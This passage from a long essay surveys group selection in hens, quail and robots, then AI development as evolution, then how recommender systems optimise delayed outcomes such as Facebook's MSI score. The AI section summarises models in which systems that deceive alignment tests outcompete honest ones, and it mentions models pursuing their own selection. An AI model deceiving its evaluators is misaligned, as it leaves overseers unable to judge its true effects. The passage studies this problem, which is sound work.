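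Because the unselected hens lived alone, comparing the selected hens with them can't show how much of the improvement came from better conditions in the shared cages. Two other comparisons make selection the more likely explanation. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the seventh generation, the selected hens had better plumage than both unselected and commercial hens when all of them lived in shared cages. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) recall in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* that survival got worse when breeders selected individual hens from the same original population.

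### How selecting better hens can produce worse ones

Ellen and colleagues' review explains the reversal with a simple model. A hen's genes affect its own survival and that of every cage-mate. In a cage of n hens,

total effect = effect on itself + (n − 1) × effect on each cage-mate.

Suppose a hen's genes add 10 days to its own life and take 4 days from each of its eight cage-mates, for a total effect of 10 − 32 = −22 days. A breeder who compares individual hens sees the 10 extra days and breeds from this hen. Once every hen carries the same genes, each gains 10 days from its own genes and loses 32 to its cage-mates'. A breeder who compares whole cages sees the 22-day loss straight away. The difference reward also counts an agent's effects on others, but the breeder doesn't need to know which hen harmed which.

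A cage of strangers gives the breeder only a blurred picture, because one hen's effect gets mixed up with those of eight unrelated hens. Team rewards in large groups have the same problem. In a cage of sisters, the result says more about each hen, because they share many genes. Ellen and colleagues calculated how many days of survival one generation of selection should add, for the same strength of selection throughout:

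| Breeder selects | Cage-mates | Purebred hens | Crossbred hens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hens | Unrelated | 9.7 | −8.1 |
| Single hens | Half-sisters | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Single hens | Full sisters | 15.5 | 8.1 |
| Whole cages | Unrelated | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| Whole cages | Half-sisters | 16.1 | 17.5 |
| Whole cages | Full sisters | 22.1 | 24.1 |

In the crossbred hens, genes that lengthened a hen's own life tended to shorten its cage-mates' lives. Selecting individual hens from cages of unrelated hens therefore makes survival worse. If full sisters are caged together, survival improves even when the breeder still selects individual hens. The purebred hens had no such conflict, and with unrelated cage-mates it made almost no difference whether the breeder selected individual hens or whole cages.

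Muir and colleagues tested the effect of relatedness on Japanese quail, which also fight and cannibalise each other. They bred two lines for weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage, and counted a dead bird as weighing nothing. In both lines, they estimated each bird's genetic merit from its own weight and those of its relatives, and the lines differed only in housing. When cagemates came from the same family, weight rose by 1.30 grams per selection cycle and 6.6 per cent of birds died. When they came from different families, weight rose by 0.13 grams per cycle and 8.5 per cent died.

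*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier quail experiment in which breeders selected one line only for a bird's effect on its own weight. Weight in that line did not increase, and deaths rose. Another line, selected for both this effect and a bird's effect on its cage-mates, gained 0.52 grams per hatch.

When whole families are selected, fewer families breed, so inbreeding rises faster. This kind of selection is also harder to do on a commercial farm. Over six generations, a breeding company selected hens by how long their caged relatives survived. In the three generations where lines bred for long and short survival could be compared, they differed by 26 to 29 days in survival time. But compared with unselected hens, the long-survival line lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth.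 Selection was weak because the company had to mate its birds before it knew how long most of their relatives would live.

Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, want to apply the lesson to researchers. Universities hire and promote scientists based on their individual publications and grants, which don't reflect how much they help colleagues or whether they harm students by exploiting them. Scoring groups would capture some of this help and harm. But a group score gives members no reason to care about anyone outside the group, and research groups, unlike hens in separate cages, can sabotage their rivals.

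### Small tokens and large tokens

Robots let researchers vary relatedness while keeping everything else the same. In an experiment by Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller, ten robots the size of sugar cubes pushed tokens towards a white wall. One robot could push a small token alone, earning 1 point for itself. A large token needed at least two robots and earned every robot in the group 1 point. According to Winfield's *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), the experiment used 1,000 robots in teams of ten, evolving for 300 generations.

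When the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to work together to push them in all 20 runs. When it also held small tokens, groups of unrelated robots always specialised in those, while groups of clones mostly pushed large ones.

A large token earns the group 10 points, which works out to 5 for each of the two robots pushing it. But all ten robots share the points equally, so each pusher gets only 1, the same as for a small token it could push alone, and the eight robots that did nothing also get 1. A genome for pushing large tokens therefore spreads slowly when the robots in a group are unrelated. When they are clones, every point goes to a robot with the same genome, so the genome that earns the most for the group leaves the most copies, even though the fitness function is the same. As with Kant-Q in the fishery, a group of clones shows how well a rule works when everyone follows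 it.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* found the same split with pairs of simulated robots. Helping rose to high levels when each robot's partner was its clone. With random partners, robots helped less often than they would have by chance, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

### A test of Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that a gene for helping others spreads when

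r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipients and r is how closely they are related. The altruism weight α has a threshold of the same form in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a designer writes α into the reward, whereas r depends on who shares a group with whom.

Biologists can rarely measure how much an altruistic animal gives up (c) and how much others gain (b). Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set both values directly in a simulation of eight robots and eight food items. Whenever a robot delivered an item, one output of its neural network determined whether it kept or shared the item. The robot got c points if it kept the item, but if it shared, it got nothing and the other seven split b points.

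They set r by mixing clones. A group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third has r = 0.25, because a robot's team-mate is its clone on average a quarter of the time:

(3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 7) = 0.25.

If a kept item is worth 0.75 and a shared one is worth 1 in total, an agent in this group that shares gives up 0.75 to send an average of 0.25 to clones, so the rule predicts selfishness. If r is 0.75 and a kept item is worth 0.25, the rule predicts sharing.

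The researchers combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). For each of the 25 combinations, they ran 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and nearly died out whenever r was smaller. Where the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half, while individual populations diverged.

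Hamilton derived his rule by assuming that genes have small, separate effects. In these robots, about 40 per cent of single mutations changed performance by more than a quarter, and the effect of a mutation often depended on another gene. The rule still predicted the outcome. The test was easier in another respect, because the sharer's loss and the others' gain from sharing an item were fixed, whereas the effects of leaving fish in a shared lake depend on what others do. The robots also had no memory of past encounters, so they couldn't return favours or punish selfishness.

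### Scoring a group by its weakest member

Selecting on groups requires a formula for scoring each group. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) compared three. Four simulated agents gathered food for 100 steps in a room of 16 by 16 squares, where they could beep to one another and hand food over. All four then received the same score, which was the average, largest or smallest individual haul, depending on the formula. Using the smallest haul applies the egalitarian welfare function as a fitness function.

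In clonal groups, the algorithm copied an agent three times, tested the four together and used their score to decide how often to copy that agent's genome. In mixed groups, it grouped agents from the population, and each agent then reproduced separately. Each version ran 40 times, for 50,000 generations each time.

Clonal groups scored by their average or their weakest member collected the most food. The total did not differ significantly between these two methods, but scoring by the weakest member gave a nearly equal split. When groups were scored by their largest haul, one agent ended up with most of the food. In mixed groups, scoring by the weakest member still gave the most equal split of the three methods, but the split was less equal than among clones. An agent in a mixed group can forage well and still get a low score because its team-mate forages poorly, so the score is a noisy measure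 of how good its genes are.

Schossau and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Q-learning in a smaller room. Nothing reproduces in Q-learning, so they used one central policy for all four agents in place of a clonal group, and four separate policies in place of a mixed one. Central control collected more food under every score, but this comparison is only loosely about selection, since a central policy also coordinates the agents' moves. The weakest-member score again gave the most equal split of food.

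Agents in this task give up little to help the weakest, because they all have the same abilities and the room starts full of food. The task would be harder if the others had to give up 10 units of food to raise the smallest haul by 1. The food also doesn't grow back, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would look after a shared supply. In a second task, agents crossed an intersection, and the weakest-member score again did well, especially in clonal groups. Schossau and colleagues leave open what happens when some members are selfish. They never scored an agent by its own haul, so their results don't support the abstract's claim that the method beats purely selfish strategies.

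### Markets and benchmarks as fitness functions

Training shapes AI models, but so do customers, who decide which models to pay for, and developers, who decide which ones to build on. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) treats researchers as the environment in which AI designs evolve, with benchmark choices, design intuitions and peer review as the selection pressure. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) presents a simulated market for studying competition between agents. It tracks market share, how many users an agent keeps and how concentrated the market becomes.

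Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how much each variant spreads. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will eventually meet these conditions, and describes an experiment designed to meet them. Language-model agents answer arithmetic problems in a market that favours either accuracy or low use of tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Market success determines which agents survive and influence the next generation.

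The level of selection also matters when buyers choose models. Each buyer judges a model mainly by what it does for them, much as a breeder might judge a hen by her own egg count. If a model trained to consider everyone loses customers to a less considerate rival, later developers are more likely to copy the rival.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who use AI. In its model, people can use AI to complement their own skills, use it as a substitute for those skills, or not use it. Both uses spread in a population of non-users. But substitution can also invade a population where everyone uses AI as a complement, because selection acts on each person's own payoff.

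Evaluations can also select for the wrong trait. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans control the fitness function that allocates resources. If a system's fitness is its real ability plus its success at deceiving human evaluators, evolution selects for both. For example, a system with 7 points of ability and 2 points of successful deception would outcompete an honest system with 8 points of ability.

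*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models, each with a set of "beliefs". A belief has a signal, which is how good it looks on an alignment test, and a true value, which is its real effect on the world. The test score determines how often a model reproduces. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

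In the simplest version, Eicher varied the correlation between signal and true value from 0 to 1. As the correlation increased, the final share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35 per cent to zero, and average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40. Test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told whether the signal was uncorrelated or perfectly correlated with true value.

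In a version with benign, neutral and deceptive clusters of beliefs, random mutation and strong selection raised the average test score to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. True value stayed slightly below zero. Without mutation, a population that drew 10 per cent of its beliefs from the deceptive cluster ended up with 32 per cent deceptive beliefs. This overstates the increase, because the final count can include beliefs from the neutral cluster with a positive signal and a negative value.

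### Changing what selection favours

Eicher also tested remedies. Evaluators that got better at detecting true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but test scores also fell, which could discourage developers. On its own, changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. The combination of better evaluators, changing questions and mutation raised true value by 0.12, cut deceptive beliefs by about 9 points and left test scores about the same. Eicher did not test the three in pairs, so it isn't clear that all of them are necessary.

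The breeders' remedy of scoring groups of relatives doesn't carry over easily to AI models. Copies of one model are clones, so scoring them on their joint results should favour cooperation among the copies. But the people they affect are not related to them, so the score has to include human outcomes directly, or people have to influence which models get copied.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how AI behaviour affects the growth of human populations and how human responses affect the reproduction of AI systems. In the long run, the type with the higher growth rate dominates, even if it starts out rare. If considerate models begin with 99 per cent of the population but a rival type grows 10 per cent faster per generation, the rival overtakes them after 49 generations. To prevent that, people have to keep rewarding considerate models enough to close the gap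 in growth.

The growth rate in this model is an average of logarithms, so disasters that hit everyone at once lower it sharply. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, a risky action yields three copies in a good year and none in a bad one, and a safe action always yields one. The risky action yields more on average, 1.5 copies, but a type that always takes it dies out in the first bad year. If each individual independently takes the risk a quarter of the time, the population grows by half in good years and shrinks by a quarter in bad ones, so it grows by 12.5 per cent over one good year and one bad year.

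A risk that kills individuals in bad years is less likely to wipe out their whole line if they each decide separately when to take it. Copies of an AI model share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can hit them all. If they also all took the risk in the same years, the first bad one would wipe out the line. Selection therefore favours different behaviour depending on whether the "individual" is one running copy or the model behind all of them.

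In human societies, altruists who enforce the rules can keep altruism going. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) examines which principles could do the same for AI agents. It simulates a farming economy in which language-model agents grow hops and barley and have to trade to make beer. Humans write the agents' initial preferences into a constitution, a set of principles that the agents see when they make choices, and the preferences then evolve. The simulations start with uniform populations, such as all altruists or all enforcers, and only partly confirm the theory.

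### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Biological mutations are random, but engineers, and increasingly AI systems, choose the changes they make to AI. Harris calls AI evolution "radically different" for this reason. A developer who finds a harmful trait can also try to train it away without waiting for the market to reject the model. But directed design doesn't remove the selection problem, since Harris's model of AI evolution includes it and deception still spreads when it gives an advantage. Directed design may even accelerate the problem if designers optimize for the same flawed score.

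The comparison is weaker on inheritance. A new model can take its starting weights from one predecessor, its training data from several others and its architecture from a competitor. Eicher treats all of this as the copying of separate beliefs whose effects add up. Nobody has measured real models' beliefs in this way, so the simulated percentages are not forecasts.

Human control also makes AI development look more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. Muir could change what counted as a good hen and see most of the improvement in survival by the third generation. But no single breeder chooses which AI models survive, and a company that is alone in adopting a stricter score may lose customers to one that doesn't. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* acknowledges that it is still disputed how far, and under what conditions, evolutionary processes will occur in AI systems.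 Models could also come to pursue their own selection as a goal, in which case selection would do more than favour useful habits.

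## How can consequences that arrive late be put into the objective?

Training a learned agent requires a score now, but the outcome that matters may be months away. The company that bred hens for long life had the same problem, because it had to choose its breeding birds before most of their relatives had died. Designers of learned agents can discount late outcomes less, or reward something that happens early and predicts the late outcome. Most of the evidence from real people comes from recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees next.

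### What discounting does to a late loss

Suppose an action causes a loss of 100 units 50 steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the loss counts as 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5, so an agent will accept it for a gain of 1 today. At γ = 0.99, the same loss counts as about 60.

Whether 50 steps is a long time depends on how long each step lasts. If each step is one video and a person watches 100 videos a day, a γ of 0.99 gives a video watched at the same time tomorrow 37 per cent of full weight, and one watched a week from now less than 0.1 per cent.

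A designer could simply set γ very close to 1, but this makes learning slower and noisier. (Some researchers also prefer short horizons for safety reasons.)

| γ | 100 lost at step 50 | 100 lost at step 500 | Tries per action | Rounds of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | under 0.01 | 42 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | 0.7 | 402 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | 60.6 | 4,002 | 2,301 |

The "tries" column shows how many times the agent has to try each of two actions before the difference between their average returns reaches twice its standard error. The calculation is for the case where every step's reward varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, and one action raises the return by 1. The return collects noise from all the later steps, so its variance is 1/(1 − γ²).

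The last column shows how many rounds of updates Q-learning and similar methods need before their estimates reach 90 per cent of the correct value, if every step gives a reward of 1 and all the estimates start at zero. These methods estimate the value of a situation as the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the situation that follows.

Without discounting, the return may not even be a usable score. If the task never ends, earning 1 per step and earning 2 per step both add up to infinity. An average-reward objective avoids this by maximising

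(sum of the first T rewards) / T, as T grows without limit.

In the fishery, emptying the lake gives a long-run average monthly catch of zero, while taking 50 tons a month gives an average of 50. Restraint therefore scores higher without anyone having to choose a discount factor. A permanent fall of 1 ton a month lowers the average by 1 ton whether it starts next month or in a hundred years.

However, a loss that happens only once doesn't count, because the average spreads it over infinitely many steps. The 100 units lost at step 50 count as zero, and so do ten years without fish if the lake then recovers. Standard average-reward methods also assume that the starting point makes no difference to the long-run average, which is false for a lake that can collapse permanently. The agent still has to work out which of its earlier actions caused a late change.

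### Rewarding an early signal

Designers usually look for early signals that predict the late outcome. They take records old enough to contain both, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the signals, and test it on people whose records they held out. Then they train the system on the signals. Economists call a prediction that combines several signals a surrogate index, and use it to estimate an experiment's late effects before they happen.

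Suppose that 60 per cent of visitors who save a picture on a website return the next week, compared with 30 per cent of those who don't. If 20 per cent of visitors save one, 36 per cent of all visitors return. A new ranking method raises the share who save a picture to 40 per cent, so the early signal predicts that 42 per cent of all visitors will return.

This prediction assumes that the new method affects returning only through saving, and that the link between the two stays as it was in the old records. Both assumptions may be reasonable while nobody is trying to increase saves, but they can fail once the system optimises for saves. The ranking method might get its extra saves from pictures that people save on impulse and never look at again, in which case only 36 per cent would still return. The old records wouldn't reveal this problem, because they contain few such saves. Chatbots trained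 on users' approval carry the same risk.

An obvious early signal, such as a click, can be a poor training objective. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) compared three models for a "similar items" panel in an online shop. One was trained to predict clicks, one to predict additions to the shopping cart and one to predict purchases, each on three million examples. In a twelve-day test, the purchase model raised the value of sales by more than five times as much as the click model did, while slightly reducing clicks. The click model didn't even increase clicks significantly. Clicks are far more plentiful than purchases, but in earlier tests at the company, more click data had not improved the click model further.

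### Three different long runs

"Long-term value" can mean at least three things for a recommender system. For the platform, it means retention, or whether people keep coming back. For the user, it means wellbeing, or whether life is better with the service than without it. For society, it means the effects on people's trust, knowledge and treatment of one another, including people who never use the platform. These can conflict, since a habit that someone regrets can be good for retention and bad for wellbeing, and a feed that its users enjoy can make them more hostile to everyone else.

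*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence on such outcomes, collected at a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as clicks, comments and watch time. Experiments to decide whether to launch a change typically last one or two weeks.

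An experiment lasting a few weeks can be too short even for judging the platform's own interests. Facebook removed some quality rules, such as those that demote clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall. YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

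Wellbeing is harder to measure because ranking changes have small effects on it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move wellbeing, polarisation and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 8,900 people in each for an effect of 0.03 standard deviations to reach twice its standard error. Null results from smaller experiments are therefore weak evidence that a platform has no effect.

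### Downstream rewards at Pinterest

Pinterest, a service for finding and saving pictures, has put early signals of retention into its ranking. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) start from an ideal objective that gives a reward of 1 whenever a user returns within a set time and discounts later returns by γ. They don't train on it directly because returns are sparse, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation.

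To find substitutes, they selected users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They tested which behaviour on a given day predicted at least three active days in each of the following two weeks. About 4 per cent of these low-activity users became that active. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of such days was modestly accurate. Given one user who became active and one who didn't, it would give the first a higher score 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

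Clicks were a good sign that a user would return when the researchers compared them with the user's own past activity, but a bad sign when they also adjusted for how many pictures the user had seen. Saves were a good sign under both measures, as was opening one related picture after another, which the researchers call a "rabbit hole". They point out that these are correlations and don't show that the behaviour causes people to return.

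They turned the results into three kinds of downstream reward, which credit a recommendation with what happens after it:

- Deeper sessions: the discounted sum of later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same visit.
- Quick exits: a penalty when someone opens a picture, leaves almost at once and does nothing useful afterwards.
- New interests: extra credit when someone engages with a picture unlike those they usually look at.

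The ranking model predicts each of the first two rewards and adds the weighted prediction to its predictions of immediate engagement. The researchers chose the weights to improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. For new interests, they instead doubled the weight of the relevant training examples.

They tested the rewards on the home feed for three to four weeks in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version. The reward for deeper sessions increased visits with at least one meaningful action by 0.36 per cent, time spent by 0.10 per cent and weekly active users by about 0.1 per cent. On a service with 100 million weekly users, that last increase would be about 100,000 people. The reward for new interests increased visits with a meaningful action by 0.1 per cent and raised the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of interest.

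The penalty for quick exits at first applied to any visit to a picture that lasted under one second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed retention worsening among people outside Pinterest's core users. A half-second cut-off worked better for them. After the change, meaningful visits rose by 0.16 per cent over a month, and retention trends were positive among both core and non-core users. An early signal can therefore be right on average but wrong for a particular group, and in this case the retention figures were needed to reveal the error.

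These experiments measured long-term outcomes only for the platform, and only for about a month. Fewer people hid or reported pictures under the revised penalty, which suggests that users disliked fewer pictures, but the experiments didn't measure whether users were better off.

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from Pinterest researchers, had an even shorter horizon. It used reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted sum of rewards over a single session. In live tests on a video platform, the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81 per cent. The researchers call this a gain in "user satisfaction", but they measured engagement. They trained the agent on simulated users whose behaviour came from a model that predicts immediate reactions, so the agent couldn't learn from this training whether users would feel regret the next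 day.

### Asking people whether they are satisfied

A more direct early signal comes from asking users whether they are satisfied. Li, He and colleagues (2026) did this at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. A small box below the video asked "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offered the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. It appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

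The survey box appeared on about 0.5 per cent of views, and people responded to fewer than 2 per cent of the boxes. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so clicks and watch time would far outweigh the answers in ordinary training. The researchers therefore gave the answers their own small set of parameters within the ranking model. Training on the answers changes only these parameters, and a separate training step moves the main ranking towards videos that people said they were satisfied with.

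In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the service, the changes were:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

Li and colleagues take the increase in time spent as evidence of "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization". But they measured the platform's retention over only seven days, which is too short to support that claim. They also measured users' satisfaction with single videos, which is not the same as wellbeing, because someone can like every video and still wish they had gone to bed earlier.

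They also checked the survey against people's other reactions, which were stronger than average for videos people called satisfying and weaker for the rest. This makes it less likely that the answers were random. But the check relies on the same signals the survey is supposed to correct, and it doesn't show that satisfaction predicts anything months later.

In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, a follow-up from the same company, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) address conflicts among behavioural signals, such as when one video holds people's attention longer but another gets more likes. They give these cases more weight in training, on the theory that the easy cases would otherwise dominate, and report better agreement with the survey answers.

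Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about single posts, but Cunningham and colleagues report that survey answers depend heavily on wording. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that the answers hardly separate good posts from very good ones. Answers are also hard to predict. One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers.

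### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is the best-documented attempt to put a late goal into a ranking objective. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family, and show less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but thought the change would be good for users and the business in the long run.

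Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe a second motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. The change was therefore meant to serve the long-term interests of both users and the platform.

The early signal for both was a score called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text 30. Multipliers adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before this adjustment, 40 long, angry comments earned 1,200 points, while 1,000 likes earned 1,000. According to an internal note reported by CNN Business, Facebook put together the first version in just over a month. The company replied that it had done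 significant research and tested several versions before launch.

The change largely worked for the platform. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. The results for users were mixed at best. In surveys in summer 2018, many people said their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which 0.5 per cent more people reported the highest level of satisfaction, and a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

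The effects on society were the most worrying, and Facebook's experiments were poorly suited to measuring them. Publishers and political parties noticed which posts the new feed promoted. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. An experiment that gives only some users the new ranking can't detect this kind of response, since both groups see posts from the same publishers.

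The MSI score counted comments as a sign that people were connecting, which may have been roughly true before 2018. Once the feed favoured comments, it also favoured arguments, and publishers supplied more of them. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", made this worse by looking further ahead. It ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it later in a chain of reshares. This was much like Pinterest's downstream reward, but it rewarded a signal that anger could increase.

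Facebook removed that part for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that removing it reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the fix, Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Facebook was now treating MSI, a substitute measure, as a goal that could override the reasons for adopting it.

The change's effect on public debate is harder to determine, because most of the evidence consists of complaints and internal reports, and political hostility was rising anyway. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) argues that the update may well have raised both political segregation and engagement with low-quality news, but presents this as an interpretation. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, studied posts from pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They found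 that politics made up a much larger share of the posts after the change because there was less non-political material. However, they measured the posts available from those pages and groups, not the posts that Facebook's ranking showed to users.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

The Facebook case raises the question of whether engagement reflects what people want at all. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered audit of Twitter that compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a feed of the newest tweets from accounts a person followed. In February 2023, 806 users rated about ten tweets from each feed, mixed together in random order.

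The engagement-based feed contained more anger than the newest-first feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Its political tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17). People liked its tweets slightly better overall (0.06) but its political tweets less (0.18). Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that engagement-based ranking makes people spend more time on the service, so more time spent did not mean that people preferred the political tweets they were shown.

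Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. Giving people what they say they want may help the user without helping society. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostile tweets became much rarer without the feed becoming more one-sided.

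They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. They also measured reactions at one moment, so the results don't cover any of the three long runs.

More recent evidence suggests that the type of engagement matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, comparing their stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with users' own.

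Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm may learn to show them more of those posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on people's own engagement include only 961 actions by 149 people. The explanation does resemble what happened when Facebook gave a comment 30 times the weight of a like.

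### Rankers built for social goals

A few field trials have changed a feed's ranking and measured social outcomes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days, showing some people more posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and others fewer. Seeing more of these posts increased sadness and anger immediately. The effect on affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party compared with one's own, was about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

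Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer trial around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankers for up to six months. One ranker ranked constructive posts higher, and another also ranked toxic ones lower. The other three added reliable news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or political posts likely to appeal to both parties.

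Across the five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. The ranker that also lowered toxic posts and the one that added news each had a significant effect on its own. Trust in other people rose, but the researchers found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

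People reported experiences that were 0.038 standard deviations worse, mainly with added news and challenges to stereotypes. They spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. X's ranking may therefore not have been on the Pareto front between social benefit and time spent, since a different ranking could improve both. However, time spent is not the same as profit, and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

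The reduction in polarisation is small enough to treat with some caution. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, which increases the chance that one looks significant by luck, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But all five estimates pointed in the same direction, and the effect is similar in size to that in the ten-day trial.

These studies differ in whose outcomes they measured and for how long:

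| Study | Duration | Platform | User | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | 12 days | Clicks and sales | – | – |
| Ben Ayed and colleagues | One session | Engagement | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 3–4 weeks | Retention | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | 7 days | Retention | Satisfaction with single videos | – |
| Facebook's tests of MSI | Up to 6 months | Comments, daily users | Satisfaction, wellbeing | – |
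| Milli and colleagues | One moment | – | Preferences, emotions | Feelings about each party |
| Epstein and colleagues | About a day | – | Match with stated values | – |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 10 days | – | Emotions | Polarisation |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Time spent | Experience, wellbeing | Polarisation, trust, knowledge |

Even polarisation is partly an early signal. People worry about it because it might lead to violence or weaken democracy, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers find little evidence for those links. Their rankers also used substitutes for polarisation itself, such as a classifier's score for compassion or curiosity in a post.

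That classifier affected only a few thousand people, so publishers had no reason to write for it. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to work better than their trial, because publishers would then gain from being constructive. But publishers could also learn to put compassionate words around the same attacks, much as they learned to provoke comments on Facebook. Testing which happens would require changing the ranking for whole regions or language communities, so that the change affected publishers' own audiences.

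## Can the rules of the system carry the objective instead of the agents?

When Facebook changed its ranking, publishers kept pursuing their own interests, but different posts now served those interests. A designer can use this effect on purpose. The designer leaves every participant self-interested, rather than widening their objectives, and trains a planner, an agent that sets taxes, prices or allocations for the others. Only the planner's score depends on the group's outcome.

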